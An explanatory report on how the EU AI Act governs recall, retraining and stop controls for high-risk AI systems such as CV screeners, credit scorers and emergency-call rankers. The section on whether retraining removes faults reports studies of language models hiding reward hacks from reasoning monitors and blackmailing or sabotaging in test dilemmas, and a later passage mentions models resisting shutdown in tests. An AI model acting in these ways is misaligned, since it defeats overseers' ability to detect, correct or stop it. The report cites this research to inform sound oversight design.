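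Once another company takes over, the original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". In the retailer's case, the vendor remains responsible for every other customer's screener and must help the retailer comply. The July 2026 amendment specified that this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing.

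The original provider does not have to help a company that rebrands or modifies its system if it has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. This exception makes sense for a general-purpose assistant. But a CV screener is high-risk from the start, so its developer probably cannot use the exception to refuse help.

Even an original provider that is willing to help may not know who needs it. As Schnurr points out, the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A provider that later discovers a dangerous fault in its base software could warn all its known customers and still miss a modified version that one of them has passed on.

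### The same screener, in the cloud and on customers' servers

Suppose a provider discovers that the current version of its CV screener, which 200 employers use, marks down applicants over 50. The fault breaches the Act's requirements and presents a risk to fundamental rights, so the provider must correct the screener, investigate the cause and inform the authorities, the employers and any other companies in the supply chain.

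The screener runs in the cloud on servers that the provider controls, and the employers reach it through a web page. The provider can disable it for all 200 customers at once, switch off only the ranking function, or restore an earlier version if that version does not have the fault. When the provider installs a repair on its servers, every customer gets it.

An employer can suspend its own use by no longer relying on the rankings, but it cannot repair the program or easily check that a repair has worked. It still needs a proper warning, because it would not learn from an error message on a web page that last month's shortlists were unreliable.

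In the customer-hosted case, the provider has delivered 200 copies, and each employer runs one on its own servers. The provider can stop new downloads straight away, which is a withdrawal. To disable the existing copies, it must already have built in a remote control, such as a licence check that the program must pass each time it starts. Some employers will block outside connections to protect applicants' data, and then the shutdown signal may not reach the program, or the check may stop the program when nothing is wrong.

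If the provider can't control the program remotely, it has to send a corrected version or ask each employer to shut its copy down. The Act does not expressly require a deployer to obey a recall notice. A notice about age discrimination gives the employer reason to suspect a risk, so the employer must suspend use under Article 26. But if the provider recalls the program only because it never carried out a required test, an employer might lawfully keep using it.

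The instructions for use partly close this gap. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of Article 13, they must describe any necessary maintenance, including software updates. A provider can therefore use them to require customers to install corrective updates within a set time. Deployers must take measures to follow the instructions, so the deadline has some legal force even without a contract.

It is uncertain how far the law excuses a provider for lacking control over its system. Recital 12 of the European Union's amending law addresses a similar problem for AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Under the recital, corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, for example as an open-source release, and providers with effective control through a web interface could also track misuse. The recital does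 not concern Article 20, but a provider of installed software could cite it to argue that a patch and a notice are enough.

An authority could answer that the provider chose how to distribute the program and should have planned for a recall. That argument is stronger against a company that sells to 200 known customers than against one that has published its program for anyone to copy.

In both versions, the list of parties to inform leaves out the rejected applicants. Article 26 requires employers to tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, but neither it nor Article 20 requires anyone to tell them later that the system was faulty. Neither article mentions reopening past decisions. Applicants would have to rely on other law, such as anti-discrimination law.

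### What the contracts need to provide

A contract cannot remove the provider's duty to correct the system, but it can make that duty practical to carry out. The two versions of the screener need different contract terms.

| Subject | Cloud version | Version on customers' servers |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | A right to cut off access despite any promise of uninterrupted service | The employer's promise to shut the program down on notice, or consent to remote disabling |
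| Repairs | Notice of what has changed and whether earlier rankings are affected | A deadline for installing updates, and confirmation from the employer |
| Finding customers | An up-to-date contact at each employer | The same, plus customer lists from resellers or their promise to forward notices |
| Records | The employer's access to past rankings and logs after a shutdown | The provider's access to relevant logs and version numbers |
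| Costs | Who pays for interrupted recruitment | Who pays for installation work and interrupted recruitment |

The terms on records matter because each company must keep only the logs it controls. In the cloud, the provider may hold most of the logs. If the provider closes the service, employers could lose the information they need to review earlier rejections. With installed software, the employer will usually hold the logs, and the provider may need them to find the cause of the fault.

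The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement, under Article 25, with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for the system. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Article 25 exempts suppliers that make tools or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for agreements with other suppliers.

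Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, recommends that these agreements have the supplier send some information without waiting for a request, such as patches, newly discovered faults and decisions to recall a component, because the provider might not know to ask for it. Schnurr also recommends that the provider be able to request information when it investigates an incident or prepares a repair.

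A provider that reaches a supplier's model over the internet typically cannot see the supplier's logs, even if the rest of its system runs on its own servers. Article 73 does not oblige suppliers to help investigate a serious incident, so Schnurr concludes that any such duty has to come from their agreement with the provider under Article 25. Schnurr lists the information that suppliers might share for monitoring, incident reports and record-keeping, but leaves a similar list for corrective action under Article 20 to later work.

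## When is retraining an acceptable fix?

The Act does not list acceptable repair methods. Retraining is acceptable if it brings the system back into conformity and the provider completes any new conformity assessment the Act requires before supplying the new version. Both conditions are harder to meet with retraining than with an ordinary software patch, because a retrained model may respond differently to almost any input.

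### What each repair can cure

Suppose a credit-scoring system gives each loan applicant a score from 0 to 1,000 and recommends refusing anyone below 600. If it starts recommending refusal for too many people who would have repaid, the provider has six main technical ways to fix it.

| Repair | What it can cure | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Changed threshold | Too many refusals or approvals overall | Applicants ranked in the wrong order |
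| Input filter | Errors caused by missing, corrupt or unusual data | Errors on ordinary applications |
| Rollback to an earlier version | A fault that a recent update introduced | Faults that the earlier version shares |
| Fine-tuning | A narrow weakness, given good examples | Faults the examples do not cover |
| Full retraining | Patterns that have gone out of date | Bias in the records used for training |
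| Removal of data | The influence of wrong or unlawfully collected records | Gaps in the data, and patterns that other records also teach |

Fixes that leave the model unchanged or restore a version the provider has already tested are quick and useful as stopgaps. However, a rollback does not help if the world has changed since the earlier version. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a small set of examples, and can make the model worse at things the examples leave out. Full retraining builds the model again from a revised dataset.

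Retraining on new data does not help if the new data contains the old bias. A CV screener trained on managers' past hiring decisions will learn the same preferences from more such decisions. Deleting a field from the data often fails too. A credit scorer that no longer receives an applicant's age can still estimate it from the length of the credit history.

The provider also has to find the cause before choosing a repair. If a bank's data feed starts to report monthly income as annual income, the model is sound and the feed needs correcting. Retraining on the wrong figures would make the model depend on them.

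### When a repair counts as a substantial modification

A repaired system needs a new conformity assessment if the repair is a substantial modification. As Schnurr explains, Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. Retraining seldom alters the purpose, so unplanned retraining is usually a substantial modification only if it affects compliance.

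Article 43 requires the new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current deployer. A bank that built a scoring program for its own use therefore still needs the assessment, even though it doesn't sell the program.

The Act's definition of "substantial modification" fits repairs poorly. A successful repair makes a non-compliant system compliant, so, read literally, it always "affects" compliance. Every unplanned repair, even a corrected threshold, would then need a new assessment. *Recital 128* seems to support this reading, because it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example.

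The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, supports a narrower reading. In Schnurr's summary, a change is substantial if it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way, and requires extra safeguards. Returning a scorer to its documented error rate does not in itself do any of this. The guide also treats software repairs as maintenance, but only if they do not affect compliance, so the question of whether retraining affects compliance remains.

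The narrower reading makes more sense for small repairs, since the Act requires providers to correct faults immediately. It is less useful for retraining, because a retrained model can make errors that the old one did not, and the provider cannot tell whether risk has risen until it has run many of the tests that a new assessment would need. Schnurr gives retraining that affects accuracy across subgroups as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

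For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the new assessment itself. Under the *Blue Guide*, the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect, so much of the extra work is documentation. The burden is heavier for the maker of a medical device, who may have to wait for an outside body's assessment while the faulty version stays switched off.

### Changes planned in advance

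A provider can avoid reassessment by planning for retraining from the start. Article 43(4) has an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That fits a credit-scoring system that adjusts itself after each repaid loan, but it fits less well if the provider retrains the model once a year and sends customers the new version. That provider can rely instead on Article 3(23), whose definition of "substantial modification" excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, whether or not the system learns by itself.

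The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A promise to "retrain as necessary" would hardly count, because nobody could assess the resulting risks. A useful plan would state what triggers retraining, which kinds of data the provider will use, what it may change in the model, and which test results will block a release. Schnurr points out that even planned changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. A broad plan requires more work at the first assessment but saves work later.

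A planned change to one system can still cause problems in others. In one of Schnurr's examples, a program estimates each hospital patient's risk before surgery, and another vendor's program uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program under a plan it declared in advance, which improves accuracy for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the alarms may now work less well because their vendor tested them with the old estimates. That vendor may not know the alarm program needs attention, since nobody has modified it.

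A series of minor updates can also amount to a substantial change. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking for this periodically, but acknowledges that such checks would add to companies' costs.

The exemption for systems already on the market gives providers a reason to prefer minor fixes, because a thorough repair may end the exemption. Many of these systems will never have had a conformity assessment in which the provider could plan for retraining.

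### The missing guidelines

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published its guidelines on substantial modification. In June, Schnurr described them as forthcoming. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), the draft the Commission released in May covers only the classification of high-risk systems, and guidance on compliance obligations will follow.

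Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. Another possible model is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, which defines substantial modification similarly. Under that draft, the test is whether a software update introduces risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, or makes known risks more likely or more severe. Applied to AI, this test would favour the narrower reading, under which a repair that only reduces risk needs no new assessment.

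### When a deployer retrains the system

A bank that retrains a purchased credit-scoring system on its own customers' records may become the system's provider under Article 25(1)(b), because retraining can be a substantial modification. The bank would then have to assess, document and monitor the new version, and correct any later faults.

Whether the vendor remains the provider after retraining depends largely on its first assessment. If the vendor planned for customers to retrain the model within set limits, and the bank keeps to them, the vendor remains the provider. If the vendor didn't plan for retraining, this is less certain. Schnurr discusses an HR department that periodically retrains a screening program on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data is of the same kind, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. Schnurr leaves open whether this crosses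 the threshold.

A deployer that discovers a dangerous fault therefore has a reason not to repair it. If it retrains the model to get the system working again sooner, it may take on all the duties of a provider. It can meet its existing duties and remain a deployer by suspending use and informing the vendor and the authority.

### A credit scorer that has drifted

This hypothetical example is set in 2029, when the rules for Annex III systems will apply. A company sells a credit-scoring system to several banks. The system's technical documentation states that it wrongly refuses no more than 13% of creditworthy applicants in any age group. At the first assessment, the rate was 10% both for applicants under 30 and for older applicants. Since then, more young people have started earning their living from short contracts, which the system learned to treat as a sign of financial trouble.

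The provider tests the current model and a retrained one on 10,000 recent applications that it did not use for training. It needs to know which refused applicants would have repaid. Banks normally never find this out, so the example assumes that they had lent to a random sample of people the program would have refused.

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 1,800 | 7,600 |
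| Wrongly refused by the current model | 324 (18%) | 760 (10%) |
| Wrongly refused by the retrained model | 198 (11%) | 874 (11.5%) |
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 400 |
| Wrongly approved by the current model | 60 (30%) | 120 (30%) |
| Wrongly approved by the retrained model | 60 (30%) | 124 (31%) |

The current model breaks the documented limit for younger applicants, so it does not conform and the provider must act. Nobody has changed the system, so the drift itself is not a substantial modification.

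**Is a new threshold enough?** Suppose a lower threshold for everyone would cut the younger group's rate to 12% but raise the number of approved applicants who default from 180 to 260. Lowering the threshold only for applicants under 30 would limit that increase, but it would treat two people with the same score differently because of their age, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. Neither option corrects what the model has learned about short contracts, so the provider retrains it on recent records.

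**Tests before release.** Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, so they can't pick whichever metric makes the new model look best. The provider also has to consider sample size. With 1,800 creditworthy young applicants, the 11% result has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which keeps it below the 13% limit. With only 180, the margin would be about 4.6 points, and the provider could not rule out a breach.

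Next, the provider could run the new model alongside the old one for a month without letting it influence decisions. It should be more careful about using the new model for some real applicants as a trial. Schnurr warns that authorities might treat such a trial as deployment of the modified system, which could require a new assessment first.

The random sample of loans also matters for retraining, because without it the model would learn only from people earlier versions had approved and would have little evidence that others were wrongly refused. When a system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its developers to reduce the risk of such feedback loops.

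The retrained model wrongly refuses 126 fewer young applicants but 114 more older ones. Total wrongful refusals fall only from 1,084 to 1,072, so a test of overall accuracy would have shown almost no improvement. Both groups are now within the documented limit. The Act doesn't specify how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss, but the provider should check whether another version could help younger applicants while wrongly refusing fewer older ones.

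Equal error rates do not produce equal results in every respect. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default, *a* the share of those defaulters whom the model approves, and *r* the share of creditworthy applicants whom it refuses. The default rate among approved applicants is then:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

For the retrained model, this gives 3.6% for the younger group and 1.8% for the older one, mainly because *p* is 10% for the younger group and 5% for the older. A bank that wanted equal default rates among its borrowers would need a stricter threshold for young applicants, which would bring back the wrongful refusals. If *p* differs between two groups, no model can equalise *a*, *r* and the default rate among approved applicants unless it approves no defaulters or refuses everyone who would repay. The provider has to decide which measure matters most, and should do so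 before retraining.

**The legal test.** Whether the provider needs a new assessment depends on its original documentation:

- The documentation provides for retraining on newer records of the same kind if any group's error rate exceeds 13%, and for release only if every group is back under the limit. The provider has followed this plan, so there is no substantial modification.
- The documentation does not mention retraining. The new model shifts errors between age groups, so it probably affects compliance, and a cautious provider would carry out a new assessment. It can include a retraining plan this time.
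- The documentation provides for retraining, but the provider has also added customers' bank transactions as a new source of data. The plan does not cover this, so the provider should carry out a new assessment.

In all three cases, the provider must update the technical documentation. Until the new version is ready, the provider could disable the scorer or have the banks' staff review every refusal of a young applicant. If the wrongful refusals already amount to a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before making changes that could affect an investigation of the cause.

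### Does retraining remove the fault?

A retrained system can pass the test that revealed a fault and still have the fault. The clearest recent evidence comes from language models.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for "reward hacks", ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures on this run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

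Anyone who monitored only the model's wording would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to remove a fault by retraining. In fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%.

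Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A dataset that showed Claude advising *users* about their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model trained on it also did best in the audit's overall category for misbehaviour.

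Retraining can improve behavior in cases outside the training data, but success on cases similar to that data is weak evidence that it has. This evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own older models in invented situations. It is also uncertain how long such repairs last. The improvements in *Teaching Claude Why* survived a later stage of training, but Anthropic's separate work on automated alignment research did not test whether gains persist after extensive training on other tasks. A provider should therefore repeat the tests for an old fault after each later update.

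Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without rebuilding the model, can also hide a fact without removing it. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten facts from language models with a little further training. Retraining from scratch without the data is more reliable. It is extremely expensive for a large language model but usually affordable for a small credit-scoring model. These limits and costs matter when a regulator orders a company to delete what it built from unlawfully collected data.

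These results carry over only partly to high-risk systems. A conventional credit scorer writes no reasoning that training could distort, and it produces a single number that the provider can check against thousands of known outcomes. But a provider that keeps adjusting the scorer until it passes one test may still fit it to that test. The provider can guard against this by holding back one bank's data for a final check only. A CV screener built on a language model is closer to the systems in these experiments. If retraining stops it from marking down women in a set of test CVs, the provider should also try CVs with different layouts, occupations and indirect signs of gender before concluding that the bias has gone.

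## Does the Act require a kill switch?

The Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems, but it does not require a switch that the provider or the state can operate remotely. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people a deployer assigns to oversee the system must be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. This requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the form of the control depends on the system.

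### Five meanings of "kill switch"

The Act never uses the term "kill switch". In discussions of AI law it can mean any of five things.

| Meaning | Who controls it | What it stops | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop control | The deployer's human overseer | The system while it is running | The provider must make it possible, where appropriate and proportionate |
| Suspension | The deployer | The deployer's own use | Required if the deployer has reason to suspect a risk |
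| Remote disabling | The provider | Some or all customers' copies | One form of corrective action, with no express duty to build it in |
| Authority's order | A market surveillance authority or the AI Office | Whatever the order covers, once a company carries it out | Available under the Act's enforcement rules |
| Model restriction | The developer of the underlying model, sometimes at the Commission's request | The model, and possibly every system built on it | Governed by the rules on general-purpose models |

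Suppose 40 emergency-call centres use the same ranking program. A shift supervisor at one centre notices that it is ranking chest pain as minor. She presses the stop control, and her dispatchers start ranking calls themselves. The centre later suspends use of the program until the vendor explains the fault. The vendor then remotely disables the program at all 40 centres. If the vendor had refused to act, an authority could have ordered it to. If the fault came from a general-purpose model, restricting that model might also affect programs unrelated to emergency calls.

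A remote switch cannot replace the stop control. If only the vendor can halt the program, the supervisor has to phone the vendor in the middle of the night and wait. The vendor also can't see whether each centre has enough staff to take over. The switch is also a security risk, because an attacker who took it over could disable 40 centres at once. Article 15, in Osborne Clarke's copy, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use or performance. A provider may still want a remote switch, because it makes the duty to correct under Article 20 much easier to carry out.

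### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's official text of *Article 14*, which the July 2026 amendment left unchanged, lists five things that overseers must be able to do: understand and monitor the system, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias), interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and intervene in the system or stop it. Disregarding an output does not stop the system. If a recruiter ignores an AI screener's ranking of one applicant and reads the CV herself, the screener still ranks every other applicant.

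The phrase "intervene in ... or interrupt" leaves some doubt about whether the Act always requires a full stop. Read literally, it would allow a provider to offer only a way to intervene, such as limiting the system to simpler functions. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), interprets the provision more strictly, as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both. A provider that offers no full stop should therefore be able to explain why stopping would be worse.

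Switching an AI system off can sometimes be unsafe. One of AESIA's examples is a smart insulin pump. If an overseer simply switched it off, the patient would get no insulin, so a better control might return the pump to a fixed dose that a doctor has set. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" leave room for such a design. Article 14(3) adds that oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting the strictness of requirements such as oversight to how severe and uncertain the risks are.

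The kind of stop control a system needs depends heavily on how autonomous it is. A CV screener that ranks applicants only when a recruiter clicks a button needs little more than the option not to click. If the same program also sends rejection emails automatically, the control has to stop the emails as well as the rankings.

The control can be outside the software. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build an oversight measure into the system, where technically feasible, or identify a measure for the deployer to carry out. Disconnecting the ranking program from the dispatchers' screens could be such a measure, but the provider must identify it before the system goes on sale. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Annex IV requires the technical documentation to assess them. An authority can therefore compare the measures the provider documented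 with those the overseer actually has.

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which rules out a stop button that doesn't work in practice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but does not require one to be present. For example, a credit scorer can run unwatched overnight if someone can step in before the scores affect anyone.

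The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority under Article 26(2). A shift supervisor who needs a director's approval to stop the system does not have that authority. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, Article 14 normally requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. It does not require two people to stop the system, so one can be enough.

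Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists "backup or fail-safe plans" as one optional way to achieve this. But a system that other people depend on can seldom halt safely without a backup, so in practice Article 14(4)(e) will often make one necessary.

A vendor can't avoid these requirements by leaving the final decision to a person. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification make clear that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status.

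### What counts as a safe state?

The Act does not define "safe state". The sensible meaning is a condition in which the halted system, and whatever depends on it, causes no further harm. Machine builders have dealt with this problem for decades. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

- **Category 0:** cut the power to the moving parts at once.
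- **Category 1:** bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. Also under the standard, resetting the emergency stop must not restart the machine, and a person has to do that with a separate action.

If a robot arm is swinging a heavy part, a category 0 stop may be the fastest way to protect someone nearby. But cutting the power may let the arm sag or drop the part unless brakes hold it. SIST's *Safety of machinery* (2018), the Slovenian edition of a standard on unexpected start-up, includes gravity and compressed springs among the energy sources that can set a machine moving. A category 1 stop slows the arm, applies the brakes and then cuts the power. A mobile robot may have to move before it is safe, for example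 if it has stopped across a fire exit. According to Computer & Automation's *Forced to act*, a trade-press article, the new EU machinery rules require a supervisor to be able to stop and restart such a machine safely or move it to a position where it poses no danger.

Article 14 will not apply directly to an industrial robot arm, because the European Union's amending law left machinery to be governed by its own regulation. A surgical robot is a medical device, so Article 14 will apply to it unless the Commission uses its power to defer to medical-device law. A surgical robot also has a different safe state, because if its arm freezes with an instrument inside a patient, the patient is not safe until the surgeon can take the instrument out.

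An emergency-call prioritiser's safe state has to include a working replacement, because people keep calling after the program stops. If a centre receives 60 calls an hour and the program saves a dispatcher one minute on each, stopping it adds 60 minutes of work every hour, which requires one extra dispatcher. If nobody is available, the queue grows and the halt itself begins to endanger callers. The program may also have ranked waiting calls wrongly before it was stopped, so dispatchers need to see which rankings are suspect and check those calls again.

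A category 1 stop is the closest comparison. The program should transfer its queue before it shuts down, because an immediate power cut could erase the list of people waiting.

**A batch credit scorer.** A bank scores 20,000 loan applications overnight and automatically sends out the decisions at 9 a.m. An overseer halts the program after 8,000 applications. If the program writes each score into the loan system as it goes, 8,000 people have a score that nobody trusts, and some of them will be sent refusals in the morning. If the program holds all its scores until a person releases them, the bank has no scores to undo.

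If the loan system treats a missing score as a reason to refuse, as some might, stopping the program would lead to refusals for the other 12,000 applications. In a safe state, the applications wait, the letters stay unsent, and staff can see which applications have scores. This resembles a category 2 stop, because the database stays on while the scoring stops. Delay can do harm too, so the bank needs staff who can handle urgent applications by hand.

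### What would a compliant design specify?

The Act gives no figures for any of this, so a provider has to derive them from the system's risks. The table shows illustrative values that a provider might specify and test for the emergency-call program.

| Question | Specification | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop it? | Any shift supervisor, without further approval | Can the supervisor on duty find and use the control unaided? |
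| How fast does it halt? | No new rankings after five seconds | Does this hold at peak load, and if part of the network has failed? |
| What happens to unfinished actions? | Waiting calls stay in the queue, marked as unranked; ambulances already on the road continue | Does any call disappear or appear twice? |
| What takes over? | Dispatchers rank calls with a printed protocol | Can the usual night staff cope in a drill at peak volume? |
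| How does it restart? | A named manager restarts it after a recorded check | Does it stay off after a power cut or a software update? |

It makes sense to let more people stop the system than restart it. An unnecessary stop wastes some time if the fallback works, whereas a hasty restart brings back the original danger. The emergency-call program is a difficult case because an unnecessary stop at a busy hour could itself lead to a death. That is a reason to give only supervisors the stop control and to protect it against accidental clicks.

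The speed of the halt is only part of the time that matters. Let *D* be the time it takes the overseer to notice a problem, *C* the time to decide, *H* the time the system takes to halt, and *W* the time until someone suffers harm. The stop control prevents that harm only if:

*D* + *C* + *H* < *W*

For the credit scorer, *W* can be several hours. If the batch finishes at 3 a.m. and the letters go out at 9, staff have six hours to spot a strange pattern, and the bank can add another day by delaying the letters.

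For a robot arm moving at one metre per second towards a hand half a metre away, *W* is half a second. A person can't reliably see the danger and press a button in that time, so the machine needs guards or sensors that stop it automatically.

The emergency-call program falls between these two. Suppose the supervisor takes three minutes to notice that it is ranking heart attacks as minor, and another minute to decide to stop it. Even if the program then halts immediately, four minutes may be too long for the first patient. The provider therefore has to design both a stop control to protect later callers and a way for the dispatcher who hears the first patient's call to override the ranking.

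Overseers often rely on alerts to notice problems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14(4) into questions for developers of recruitment software, including how the system alerts its overseers, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether human evaluations that differ from the system's output can be fed back into updates. A provider could also treat a rise in these disagreements as an alert. If recruiters normally reject 5% of a screener's rankings and suddenly reject 20%, someone should consider stopping the screener.

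In tests, some AI models have resisted being shut down. A provider should therefore put the stop control outside the model, for example in the software that passes the model's instructions to other programs. Recital 73 of the Act supports this approach, since it calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system cannot override.

### The draft European standard

European standards organisations are writing a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and opened it for public comment until 7 October, according to its catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). No final version appears to exist as of early December. Following the draft does not yet give a provider a presumption of compliance with the Act, because a European standard has that effect only after the Commission publishes a reference to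 it in the EU's Official Journal.

The draft's table of contents, available from DIN, lists clauses on most of the questions above, including the "reaction timeframe", cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload and conflict. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for "safe state transition". It also covers testing for automation bias and the limits on leaving oversight measures to the deployer.

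These headings suggest that the drafters do not expect a person to watch every system constantly. The three kinds of measure suit different systems. A bank can review a batch of finished scores before releasing them, while a call centre needs an alert or continuous monitoring.

The standard will still leave much to the provider. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's project page, describes it as not specific to any sector. A document that has to serve banks, hospitals and employers can require a safe state but can hardly list the safe states of all their systems. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance on human oversight of AI, but only European standards give a presumption of conformity under the Act.

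Older guidance can be confusing on this point because AESIA's guide and a page by the German engineering association VDE both refer to Part 1 of the standard, which was originally going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. Part 3 became an approved project at the Serbian standards institute (ISS) in March 2026, according to the institute's entry, *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026).

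Outsiders can see little of how these standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN also charges at least €105.20 for the draft text. The price is small for a provider, but it discourages patients and rejected applicants, whom oversight is supposed to protect, from reading the rules.

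### Can people use a stop control in time?

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes several ways human intervention can fail. The user may not notice the error. The user may notice it but have no chance to act before it takes effect, for example because an agent carried out an important step without asking for approval. The user may also try to stop the system or take over without regaining control. A well-engineered stop control addresses the third problem and part of the second. The user still has to notice the error unless the system raises an alarm.

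*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats noticing as a signal detection task. Overseers collect evidence until they have enough to justify intervening, and what they consider enough depends partly on how costly they think errors and interventions are. A simple formula shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability that the system is faulty, *F* the harm that stopping a faulty system would prevent, and *S* the harm from stopping a sound one. Stopping is worthwhile if *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, which means:

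*p* > *S* / (*S* + *F*)

If *F* is nine times as large as *S*, the overseer should stop the system once there is more than a 10% chance that it is faulty. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. A good fallback reduces *S*, so the overseer can act on weaker evidence. In a call centre without spare dispatchers, the threshold is high, and the supervisor will probably wait too long even if the stop button works.

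Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often fail to gather the evidence in the first place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, who had people perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid. When the aid, which was reliable but not perfect, failed to point out an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. The same source cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

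*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a more recent example from medical imaging, a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues. In the study, 40 clinicians each looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans both with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, which shows that their review failed to catch many of the AI's mistakes. Because this figure is a share of the errors that remained, it does not show that the clinicians did worse with AI overall.

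*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising an AI agent on tasks that sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning an error that produced no visible failure. Participants often felt very confident after missing one, and seeing the results of the previous round did not correct their confidence. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive, but they fit a familiar pattern in which people are careful for a short time after a scare.

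*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment, with 36 participants overseeing a coding agent. It attributes the missed defects to participants running generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. A recruiter would make the same mistake if they confirmed that a screener had produced a shortlist but didn't check whom it had left out.

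Review also takes a lot of work, and the amount is hard to predict from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. A deployer that plans its staffing from accuracy alone could easily have too few overseers.

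Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control from the automation in non-urgent situations. The drivers' times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At the simulated speed of 70 miles per hour, a car would travel about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

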